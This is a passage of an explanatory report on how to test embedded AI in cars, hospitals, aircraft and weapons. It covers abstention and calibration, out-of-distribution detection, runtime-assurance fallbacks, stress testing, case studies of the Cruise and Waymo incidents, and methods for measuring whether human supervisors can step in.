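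Experts even disagree about how much of the approach has to be new. The 2025 study calls for a new engineering discipline that combines machine learning with systems engineering. Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, also sees a lack of consensus on how to diagnose and eliminate AI hazards, but looks for lessons in system safety, a field that has dealt with accidents involving software for decades and covers the whole setting in which people use a machine, not just the model. Helmer and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that the goals of testing stay the same but some of the methods have to change.

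### What the expert reviews found missing

Participants at the 2021 Maryland workshop said that AI developers often treat the human operator as an afterthought or a limit on the machine's performance. ARLIS wanted testers to judge the person and machine as one system, but found that testers had no agreed measures for doing so. Engineers call qualities such as usability, flexibility and survivability "-ilities". People on a project often disagree about which of these matter most, and nobody has clearly defined them. The workshop also left open who is responsible when a machine acts faster than its supervisor can.

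Two years later, the National Academies found that the US military lacked more basic things. The Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing and maintaining AI. The Pentagon's operational testing office had published no formal guidance on testing AI, and there was no clear line between developmental and operational testing of AI. An official from that office asked, as the committee had, "How much testing is enough?" and said that the office's proven test designs were insufficient for AI. The committee thought that the Air Force was no further behind than most other government bodies. It also found that contractors' tools mostly checked the accuracy of vision models in isolation. The Department of Defense has since filled part of the gap with its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing, but the guidebook offers only advice and sets no common pass mark.

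The 2025 study looked beyond the military to areas including cars, medical robots and power grids. It found that government guidance on AI had improved but could not by itself meet the strict requirements of safety-critical systems. New test methods were still needed, both for problems that all sectors share and for those specific to one. The research gaps included ways to express the uncertainty in a model's complex predictions and to evaluate a system's resilience over its whole life. All three reviews are American and two are military, so their findings are less relevant to a hospital in Europe, for example. But each review found that important methods were missing, even though their remits differed.

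Cummings has not changed her view since 2023. In her keynote slides, *Systems Engineering & Safety-Critical AI*, she repeats her three sources of uncertainty and says that testing and certification need "significantly more effort". In 2026 she urged governments to replace vague guidelines with specific protocols and to invest in physical test ranges. She also blamed competition between self-driving companies, which don't share what they learn from crashes. In commercial aviation, by contrast, sharing accident reports was key to solving the problems that came with automation in the 1990s. Her case against generative AI in weapons is partly dated because some of it relies on results from GPT-4, released in 2023, but her argument about testing doesn't depend on it. Axios' *Texas Testbed* reported in April 2026 that, according to researchers, the ability to measure the safety of self-driving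 systems, especially in rare situations, was still catching up.

### Do cars, wards and weapons need the same test?

Some of this disagreement may be reasonable. At the Seoul session, Manoj Harjani of Nanyang Technological University called absolute consensus between militaries "unrealistic" and suggested aiming for standards that are more widely accepted. He also warned that standards can become political, with people arguing about who wrote them instead of what they contain.

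The case for separate methods is even stronger across industries. A driver may have two seconds to respond and a doctor reading a scan may have ten minutes, so a test of reaction time would be of little use to a hospital. Acceptable risk differs too, and Cummings's 2023 paper itself says that the risk people accept in a self-driving military tank may be very different from the risk they accept in a family car. Regulators also get involved at different times. According to the National Academies, the US aviation regulator generally works with developers from early in a safety system's design, while the road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end. A test that relied on early access to the design would therefore suit aircraft better than cars.

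Agreement is easier within one field, especially on a narrow task. For automated lane keeping, a United Nations regulation sets standard scenarios that a car must pass before it can go on sale. The National Academies support this approach but warn that test tracks alone can't cover the variety of real conditions. Even for cars, countries have disagreed about who should do the testing. Henry Liu, a researcher who proposed a basic driving test for self-driving cars, told Fortune (2024) that Europe and China already used third-party tests, while the United States still let companies certify their own vehicles.

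So tests for cars, hospital wards and weapons probably can't and shouldn't share scenarios and pass marks. But it would still help if testers in every field reported whether the supervisor noticed the failure, how much time was left, and what state the system ended up in. A hospital couldn't copy a carmaker's test, but it could learn from the carmaker's results that well-trained people stop checking a machine after months without an error. It could then test its own doctors after months of use as well as in their first week.

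## How can one test whether the AI recognises its failure and falls back safely?

When embedded AI goes wrong, the machine has to detect that its output may be wrong and switch to something safer, such as a simpler controller, a stop or a request for help. Testers need to check both steps, because a machine can detect a problem and then respond in a way that makes it worse.

### Abstaining when unsure

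Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each label. A designer can set a threshold below which the system gives no answer and refers the case to a person. Researchers call this selective prediction and measure it by coverage, the share of cases that the AI answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

Suppose a hospital tool reads 1,000 scans and would get 50 of them wrong. It abstains on 100 scans, including 40 of those 50. Coverage is then 90 percent, and the error rate on the 900 scans it answers is 10 ÷ 900, or about 1.1 percent, compared with 5 percent without abstention. The remaining ten errors are silent failures because they reach the doctor as confident answers. A doctor who has just seen the tool refer its doubtful cases also has some reason to trust the rest. A tester should report the ten errors as well as the 1.1 percent, and check what those ten scans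 have in common.

Abstaining on 100 scans at random would catch only about five of the 50 errors, while a tool that ranked its answers perfectly could catch all 50 by abstaining on just 50 scans. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a real system falls short of perfect ranking. If the AI is right in a share *a* of all cases, perfect ranking gives an accuracy of 1 at any coverage up to *a*, and *a* ÷ *c* at a higher coverage *c*. The hospital tool has *a* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.90, so perfect ranking would give an accuracy of 1. Its actual accuracy was about 0.989, a gap of 0.011. At a coverage of 0.97, even perfect ranking would give only about 0.979, because the tool would have to answer 20 of the scans it gets wrong.

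Calibration is different from good ranking, though people often confuse the two. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90 percent of its answers with 0.9 confidence are correct. To calculate the expected calibration error, testers group answers by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average these differences, weighted by group size. Calibration matters to a doctor who reads the confidence score on the screen, but it doesn't guarantee useful abstention. If the hospital tool gave all 1,000 scans a confidence of 0.95, it could be perfectly calibrated, and still no threshold could separate its errors from its correct answers.

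Developers often recalibrate a trained model by rescaling its scores. This can make the scores match the model's actual accuracy more closely while leaving the cases in almost the same order, so the tool abstains on almost the same scans. Rabanser and Papernot tested this on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to confidences, consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order. A vendor who shows that a model is well calibrated therefore hasn't shown that it abstains on the right cases.

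### Confidence on unfamiliar data

A confidence threshold that works on familiar data can fail when conditions change, which is when a supervisor most needs the warning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into numbers that a small classifier uses to label it. The study added simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise to satellite and aerial images at five levels of severity. On clean images, abstaining on the least confident 10 percent made the remaining answers more accurate. The gain shrank to about zero as the images got worse, and for a few encoders abstaining made the remaining answers slightly less accurate. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent and the models were still overconfident.

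The usual remedies for miscalibration did little. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images as is standard, left the calibration error of the encoders trained on satellite and aerial images at about 0.40 under moderate cloud. Averaging several classifiers helped somewhat. A classifier based on Gaussian processes roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

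Encoders trained on satellite and aerial images became more overconfident on damaged images than those trained on ordinary photographs, although both had been equally accurate and equally well calibrated on clean data. A buyer who compared them only on clean images would not have seen this difference. The damage was artificial, and Lehmann and colleagues trained only the small classifier on top of each encoder, so a fully retrained model might behave differently. But Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern with a real change of conditions. When they tested a cancer detector on images from a hospital system absent from its training data, abstention fell further below the ideal, and they describe such models as "over-confidently wrong".

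Testers can also remove some of the evidence and check whether the AI's confidence drops. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) did this with Google's Gemini model by cutting the number of video frames to a third. The model's confidence fell only modestly.

Better scores can help a system decide when to abstain. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) introduced scores based on likelihood ratios, which did better than existing methods on a range of altered image and language data. However, no score can work for every possible change to the data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that a guarantee covering arbitrary changes has to assume something about the task or let the system decline to act in some cases. Anyone who claims that abstention works should therefore name the changes tested.

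### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Designers can also add a separate out-of-distribution detector, which compares each input with the training data, often by measuring the distance between them in the network's internal representations.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) defines the two standard scores. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as more anomalous than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95 percent of familiar inputs.

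The 95 percent setting is convenient for comparing detectors, but it can raise too many false alarms in use. Suppose a car meets 10,000 scenes a day, ten of them unfamiliar, and its detector has an FPR95 of 30 percent. It flags seven of the ten, but also 5 percent of the familiar scenes, about 500, so only one alarm in 72 is genuine. Even a detector that caught all ten would raise about 50 false alarms for each genuine one at this setting. A tester should decide how many false alarms a day the system can tolerate, set the threshold to stay within that limit, and then count the unfamiliar scenes the detector misses.

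Published rankings are a poor guide to which detector will work. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors across 17 kinds of image data. The detector with the best average result did very badly on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, and the one with the best worst-case result still did badly on two other sets. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tested detectors on a simulated spacecraft and found that the best choice depended on what had gone wrong with the controls.

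A detector may miss unfamiliar inputs because it fails to use information in the network, or because the network lacks that information. *MOOD* (2026) tested 15 detectors on networks that predict the properties of materials. It also tested a simple classifier that, unlike the detectors, had labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar materials. On some tasks this classifier scored between 0.7 and 1.0, while the best detector on average stayed near 0.5 or 0.6, so the network's internal numbers contained information that the detector didn't use. On other tasks even the classifier did little better than guessing. Developers would have to change the network for those tasks, because a new detector wouldn't help.

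The test itself can be faulty. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector that scored 0.326, worse than guessing, on a supposedly unfamiliar type of document that was in the model's training data. After the researchers retrained the model without that type, the detector scored 0.911 on it. Anyone buying a model from a supplier who keeps the training data secret could easily make the same mistake of testing with familiar material.

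Other methods estimate how accurate a model will be on a batch of new, unlabelled data. A hospital could use one to check whether a new scanner had made its AI tool less accurate. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. They worked for some changes, including artificial blur and noise, but not for every kind of real-world change. Testers should use artificial corruption because it is easy to produce and repeat, but they also need data from a place or season that the developers didn't use.

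### Deferring to a person

Abstention depends only on the AI's confidence. In learning to defer, developers use records of both the AI's and the person's answers to train the system to send each case to whichever is more likely to get it right. If the AI has a 70 percent chance of being right about a scan and the doctor gets 60 percent of such scans right, the system should keep the scan even though the AI is unsure. The hospital tool would have got 40 of its 100 referred scans wrong, so referring them helps only if the doctor gets fewer than 40 wrong. The doctor may not do better, because doctors may find the same scans hard.

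Most systems that defer to a person assume that the person is equally reliable all day, as Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*. Their system uses the person's recent results to adjust for fatigue and bias. They tested it on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech. But it needs fairly prompt feedback on whether the person was right, and a hospital may not have that for months.

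*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) leaves expert availability and changes in expert behaviour out of its analysis, and warns that a deferral system may rely too much on imperfect experts. A tester can simulate a doctor whose performance declines during a night shift, or who doesn't answer at all, and record what the system does with the cases it would normally refer.

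### Switching to a simpler controller

If an AI stops steering a moving machine, something else has to steer it. Runtime assurance provides the substitute, most often through a design called the Simplex architecture. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes it as a high-performance but unverified controller paired with a simple backup that engineers can verify. A monitor tracks the machine's state, and a switch gives control to the backup when the machine gets close to an unsafe region, so engineers don't have to verify the AI itself. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), the aim is to limit the AI's authority to conditions where the safety assumptions still hold.

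Suppose an imaginary warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second. Its backup controller only brakes, at 1 metre per second squared, so the robot needs *v*² ÷ 2*a* = 2 metres to stop. The monitor and switch take a quarter of a second, during which the robot travels another half metre. The monitor therefore has to trigger when an obstacle is 2.5 metres away, regardless of why the AI is heading towards it. On a wet floor, the brakes might slow the robot only half as quickly, and it would need 4.5 metres in total. If the monitor were still set to 2.5 metres, the robot could hit a shelf at about 1.4 metres per second even though every component worked as designed.

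Engineers could always set the monitor to 4.5 metres, but the robot would brake needlessly on dry floors. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, deal with this by calculating, as the robot moves, the conditions from which a backup can still recover it. Their system can also choose between several backups, and it kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults.

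Experts disagree about how much must be proved before the machine goes into use. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that thoroughly verifies the backup, the monitor and the switching logic in advance. The other school assumes nothing about the backup and checks its plans while the machine is running, so that the machine can always return to the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that a design of the second type is safe in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In a case study, the design prevented collisions within groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

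Such proofs hold only if their assumptions do. The robot's monitor can't measure the distance to a shelf that the sensors don't detect, and a backup that uses the same faulty camera as the AI may fail when the AI does. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* applies the idea to perception. Different algorithms or sensors are less likely to share a fault.

Switching back to the AI needs testing too. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) explains that in the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. The paper's own design can return control to the AI and retrain it. A tester would want to know whether the original problem had passed before the AI took over again.

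### Causing failures on purpose

A fallback can fail in three ways. The monitor may trigger too late, the fallback may not reach its target state, or it may reach a state that is unsafe in that location. For the warehouse robot, a tester would record how far it was from the shelf when the monitor triggered, whether it stopped, and what was around it when it did. A robot that stops in time but in front of a moving forklift has still failed in the third way.

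Failure injection lets testers run all three without waiting for a real fault. They might freeze a camera image, delay the lidar by half a second or weaken the brakes. *OOD-RL-Bench* tested eight detectors using nine kinds of anomaly on a neural network that lands a spacecraft in LunarLander, a simple simulated game. The detector that was best at noticing changes in how the craft responded took longer to do so. An alarm after the craft has hit the ground is useless even if it counts as a correct detection, so testers should record how much time was left when the alarm sounded.

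Testers should also inject outputs that are wrong but look normal. For Uber's test car, they could have replayed a series of changing labels for the same pedestrian, each in the correct format, and checked whether anything in the car responded.

Somebody still has to think of the faults. Adaptive stress testing hands part of that work to a search program, which looks for the most likely path to a failure in a simulation. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

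maximise *P*(*s*₀, *a*₀, …, *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), subject to *s*ₜ ∈ *E*.

Here *s* is the simulation's state at each step, *a* is a disturbance that the search program chooses, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian changing direction, and *E* is the set of failures the tester is looking for. The simulator only has to reset, advance by a step and report whether a failure has occurred. The program improves its choices through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

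Suppose a simulated car hits a pedestrian if she suddenly sprints, which has a one in a million chance, or if three small, independent sensor errors occur in a row, each with a one in 20 chance. The three errors together have a one in 8,000 chance, so the search should lead the tester to them, though the sprint may be easier to imagine.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) used the method to find likely near-collisions with a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, without needing to know how the prototype worked. Another version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would be useful after a software update.

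Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that the search tends to produce crashes that no car could have avoided, and to find the same few types repeatedly. Adding knowledge about driving to the search produced a wider range of failures. Detailed simulations also take a lot of computation. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, first searched a less detailed simulator that needs less computation, then used what they found to guide the search in a detailed one. The search then needed far fewer steps in the detailed simulator.

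Whether the search tests for graceful failure depends on how the tester defines *E*, the event it looks for. If *E* is "collision", the search finds crashes. If *E* is "collision with no alarm in the previous three seconds", it finds silent failures. If *E* is "stopped on a railway crossing", it finds bad fallbacks. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than one that finds a failure, because the simulator may be unable to represent the failure.

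### Pulling a fighter jet out of a dive

Runtime assurance has a very good record in one narrow job, which is pulling a fighter jet up when it is about to fly into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this. It guards against errors by the human pilot, not by an AI, but much like Simplex, it watches for danger and switches to a simple recovery manoeuvre. According to Defence Blog, it needs no action from the pilot, who may be distracted or unconscious.

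US Air Force F-16s flew into the ground 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system, Auto GCAS, with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Fighter Sweep describes one save in which the system took over a student pilot's jet at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. Just under 30 seconds passed between loss of control and recovery, and a pilot who has passed out may not wake up in that time.

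The designers took false alarms seriously. Air Combat Command lists a requirement that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would have little patience with a system that pulled up each time. Pilots can override the system, though a writer for Fighter Sweep had yet to meet an F-16 pilot who disliked it.

The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98 percent of F-16 deaths of this kind. This figure and the counts of saves come from organisations that developed the system, and the counts leave out needless activations. Still, a dozen recovered aircraft are hard to dismiss. A simple fallback suits this job unusually well because the ground doesn't move, engineers can map it in advance, and climbing is nearly always the safer choice. The main exception is when another aircraft is overhead. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*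 (Weber, 2024) describes a companion system that the developers have since built to prevent collisions in the air.

### The Cruise crash

No manoeuvre on a city street is as dependable as a climb is for an aircraft. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and then did further harm by pulling over. Carrier Management (2024) reported that she was injured but survived.

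In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) compiled a timeline from an investigation commissioned by Cruise. The robotaxi's software had tracked the woman for more than half a minute. Almost five seconds before the robotaxi hit her, its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not consider whether they might collide. It stopped tracking her reliably two seconds before it hit her, although its camera had recorded the Nissan hitting her. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her. If it had started braking then, it would have avoided her, but it braked hard only after the impact.

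The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It had detected a collision but classified it as a side impact, and responded by pulling over to reach what the industry then called a minimal risk condition. By the time remote staff connected, within five seconds of the impact, the car was already dragging her, at up to 7.7 mph.

A much cruder check ended the dragging. The woman's body held the car back and made a wheel spin, which caused the software to enter a degraded mode. The investigators' report says at one point that this mode triggers an immediate stop, but the car took another three seconds to slow to a stop. Without this check, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet instead of about 20.

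The monitor triggered quickly, and the pull-over would probably have ended in a stable stop. But moving at all was dangerous before anyone knew where the woman was. The investigators found no hardware or software fault, so disabling components one at a time would not have exposed the problem, just as it would not have with Uber's car. A better test would stage a collision, put a dummy at various places around and under the car, and fail the car if it moves before locating the dummy.

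Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. He also thinks that Cruise removed its safety drivers too early, since a person in the car could have prevented the dragging. Krisher (2023) reported for the Associated Press that Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software so that they would stay still in similar cases. But Koopman suggests that the company might have wanted its cars to move because people had already criticised it heavily for robotaxis that got stuck and blocked traffic.

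### The cost of false alarms

Fallbacks that trigger needlessly can also do harm, especially if many trigger at once. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff. The blackout caused so many requests at once that replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. A comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some stopped robotaxis blocked others. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution during its early operations. After the blackout, it began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with less delay.

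Most of those requests were probably unnecessary, given how many lights the cars crossed successfully. But some harmful stops are correct responses to real hazards. Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reported that Waymo paused its service there in November 2026 after cars that couldn't get through flooded streets caused traffic jams. The cars needed to stop somewhere else or turn round earlier. Making them less cautious would be the wrong fix, because a car shouldn't drive into deep water. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen robotaxis getting in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

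In July 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, said it had found a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters, while others had driven into active emergency scenes, according to Carrier Management (2026). A car may block an ambulance because it is too cautious, or drive past flares because it isn't cautious enough, so a single sensitivity setting can't fix both.

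Where there is a real trade-off, testers can at least quantify it. The hospital tool's first 100 referrals caught 40 errors, one for every 2.5 scans. If referring another 100 caught six more, about one for every 17 scans, silent failures would fall from ten to four, but the doctor would have twice as many scans to review. The extra work may well be justified for cancer but not for a sprained ankle. This estimate also assumes that the doctor checks the two-hundredth scan as carefully as the first, which testers can't establish by testing the machine alone.

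An average rate of false alarms can hide the worst case. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked well enough in smaller outages. To find their limit beforehand, a tester would have had to simulate a blackout affecting the whole fleet, with the real number of remote staff on duty, and measure how long each car waited in the road.

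## How can one test whether supervisors are able to step in?

A supervisor can prevent harm only if there is enough time. In the simplest case, one person watches one system. After the first sign of trouble, that person has to notice it, understand what is wrong and take an action that works, all before the harm occurs:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act ≤ time from first sign to harm.

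Suppose a car is driving itself at 20 metres per second, about 45 mph, towards a broken-down lorry that its software has missed. An attentive driver could tell that something is wrong when the lorry is 100 metres away. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car needs 25 metres to stop, so the driver has to brake within the first 75 metres. That leaves 3.75 seconds to look up, realise that the car isn't going to stop, and press the brake.

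A tester can work out this limit before recruiting any drivers, and should then count how many drivers meet it rather than average their times. If ten drivers take two seconds and ten take five, half of them hit the lorry even though the average, 3.5 seconds, is within the limit.

An alarm can shorten the time a driver takes to notice a problem. If the car's sensors detect the problem before a person could see it, the alarm also gives the driver an earlier first sign and so more time to respond. But a driver who responds well to alarms may still miss a silent failure, so testers need to run the same scenario with and without an alarm.

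### Timing what happens in someone's head

Testers can time noticing fairly easily with an eye tracker, which records when the driver first looks at the lorry. People can look at something without taking it in, so testers may also ask drivers to press a button when they spot a problem. The controls show when the driver acted and how hard. Testers should also record how close the car came to the lorry and whether it swerved into another lane, because drivers can respond quickly but badly.

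Testers also have to count the people who never respond. If 14 of 20 drivers brake after an average of two seconds and the other six do nothing and crash, reporting an average response time of two seconds is accurate but leaves out the six crashes.

Understanding is the hardest part to measure. Researchers call a person's grasp of what is going on "situation awareness". In the standard model, by the human factors researcher Mica Endsley, it has three levels: perceiving the relevant things, understanding what they mean, and predicting what will happen next. One way to measure it is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as "Is there a car in the left lane?", "Is the automation steering?" and "What will it do at the next junction?" This works even when nothing has failed, which is useful when the AI rarely fails. But people who know which questions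 are coming can prepare for them, and someone who answers well may still act too slowly.

The third level can matter most. In a set of slides on automation, Endsley lists the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, where the crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. At 145 knots, a 3.3-degree descent is about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have been descending almost four times as fast as they intended. If that is what happened, the automation correctly followed the crew's setting, and there was no fault to detect. Asking the pilots what the aircraft was about to do could have revealed the misunderstanding.

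### Out of the loop

People who have only watched a machine do a task tend to take over less well than people who have been doing it themselves. Endsley's slides describe this out-of-the-loop problem as trouble detecting that the system has failed, and then trouble understanding what state it is in.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this problem using a navigation task and an expert system, a program designed to imitate a specialist's decisions. They varied how much control people kept before the expert system failed. Lower situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of control people had kept made a large difference to how much awareness they lost. According to the paper, the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. If so, a camera that checks whether a driver's eyes are on the road is useful but can't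 show whether the driver is ready to step in, because a driver can watch the road passively.

One experiment on one task is weak evidence for cars or hospitals. Onnasch et al. (2014) combined 18 experiments, selected by criteria that Jamieson and Skraaning call reasonable. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The stages of a task are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The degree of automation is higher if the machine does more of the work at a given stage or takes on later stages.

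Few of the experiments reported effect sizes that could be compared, so the meta-analysis ranked the conditions within each experiment. It then calculated Kendall's tau, which is +1 if two rankings agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
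| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

So more automation tended to improve routine work and worsen recovery from failure. Six experiments compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also choose the action, and the pattern was much stronger in these, with averages of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. A doctor is therefore likely to be better prepared for the failure of a tool that highlights abnormal readings than for the failure of one that selects the treatment.

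The −0.90 comes from very few experiments, and most participants in the 18 experiments were students. The breakdowns were also complete, so people had to do the task by hand, whereas a silent failure gives the supervisor less reason to step in. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple ones, and they would rather build up principles from observation. That is a good reason not to use −0.34 in a safety calculation, but the direction of the effect is enough to justify testing recovery again whenever designers automate more of a task, even if routine results have improved.

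Supervisors can also fail while looking at the problem. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it against other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice.

To measure how much a tool biases its supervisors, testers need to know how well people do without it. Suppose a hospital tool misses five tumours in a set of 100 scans. Doctors who read the scans alone find four of those five on average, but doctors who see the tool's output first find only two. The bias accounts for two of the second group's three misses, and the other tumour was hard to see even without the tool. Without the first group, a tester would have blamed the tool for all three. The set should also include healthy scans that the tool marks as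 cancer, because a doctor who catches one kind of error may miss the other.

### Drivers and remote staff

In a typical takeover experiment, a simulated car drives itself for a while and then either signals the driver to take over or heads towards a hazard without warning. The result depends heavily on what the driver was doing at the time. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driver studies, found that situation awareness deteriorates when drivers do other things, both in highly automated driving and with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one in front. Drivers using cruise control still have to attend to the road, but those in a highly automated car can turn to something else, so an experiment that instructs them to watch the road measures the best case.

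It is less clear how often drivers look away from the road in cars that are only partly automated. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, report that some studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road while others did not, and that findings on mental workload were also mixed. A manufacturer would do better to measure glances in its own car than to rely on figures from other cars.

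A test should measure how long supervisors look away as well as how often. In the example of the broken-down lorry, a driver who needs two seconds to respond once looking at the road has 1.75 seconds to spare. A single long glance away could be fatal, as in Tempe, even though many short ones might do no harm.

The connection adds a delay for remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey on an inquiry that began in February 2026, gives the answers of seven American companies that run automated vehicles. Among those that gave figures, the average one-way delay ranged from about 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and one company's worst case was 500 milliseconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moving at 10 mph, the top speed at which Tesla lets its staff drive remotely,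 covers about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

Most remote assistants only answer questions, though, and for them a third of a second matters much less than whether the answer is right. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Waymo, like the other companies, had assured the senator's office that its software could reject bad advice. Testers can check this by giving a car wrong advice on a closed course, and they can test the assistants by showing them scenes in which the obvious answer is wrong.

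All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their cars need help. Without that number, outsiders can't estimate how busy the assistants are.

### Planting failures

Airports test whether screeners still notice rare dangers by using software that occasionally adds a false image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener flags it, the software shows that it was a test, and otherwise it records a miss. A screener may never see a real bomb, but the false images give managers plenty of results and give the screener a reason to keep looking.

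The same method works for AI errors, and testers call the planted errors seeded failures. A hospital could take old scans with diagnoses confirmed by later tests and add them to a doctor's list, each with a wrong reading from the AI tool. The software would have to remove each scan before it could affect a patient's care. A robotaxi company could mix recorded scenes into its assistants' live requests. Tests that expose drivers to dangerous errors belong on a closed track or in a simulator, but a company could test a harmless error on the road, such as a wrong speed limit on the display.

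Seeded failures also help managers estimate how many real errors officers miss. Suppose managers plant 100 wrong labels among the aerial images that a group of officers reviews, and the officers catch 90. In the same month, they catch 18 real errors. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, 18 is 90 percent of the total, so there were about 20 and the officers missed two. But if the real ones are subtler and the officers catch only 60 percent of them, there were 30 and the officers missed 12. The accuracy of the estimate therefore depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones. Managers can easily reuse real errors that officers caught earlier, but these were probably easier to spot than the ones officers missed.

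People who expect a test watch more closely, and they may also learn to recognise the planted errors or start rejecting good outputs to be safe. Testers can estimate the effect by telling only half the participants that errors are coming. If that half catches 95 percent of the errors and the other half catches 80 percent, the lower figure is a better estimate of performance on an ordinary day. Testers should also count how many correct outputs each group rejects.

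It is hard to surprise the same driver twice. If 20 drivers each face five failures, the test produces 100 results, but only 20 come from surprised drivers, because after the first failure a driver knows that the car can fail. Testers should report the first failures separately. Earlier research had already found that experiencing failures in training changes how people use automation, but none of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included such training.

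If testers plant errors during a trial but stop when the system goes into service, the trial may overstate how well supervisors will perform later, because the planted errors may have kept them alert. An airport that keeps showing its screeners false images of threats avoids this problem, because they work under the same conditions in which they were tested.

### Twelve people and 800 cars

An alert, well-trained remote assistant may still answer too late because other cars are ahead in the queue. When systems share supervisors, the time available for a supervisor to step in must also cover the wait for one to become free.

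In an invented example, 12 assistants support a fleet of 800 robotaxis. Each request takes a minute to answer, so the team can handle 720 an hour. On a normal day, each car sends a request about once every two hours of driving. The assistants therefore receive roughly 400 requests an hour and are busy about 55 percent of the time.

Then something happens across the whole city, and each car needs help five times per hour of driving. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 4,000 requests an hour. But a car that is waiting for an answer isn't driving, so it doesn't run into new problems. The number of moving cars falls until their requests match what the team can answer:

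moving cars × 5 = 720, so moving cars = 144.

The other 656 are stopped in the road. The team clears 720 requests an hour, so each stop lasts 656 ÷ 720 of an hour, or about 55 minutes. The table gives results for two rates in between, assuming that requests arrive at random and answers take a minute on average.

| Requests per car per hour of driving | Assistants' time in use | Cars moving | Time from request to answer |
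|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 793 | about 1 minute |
| 0.8 | 87% | 786 | about 1.4 minutes |
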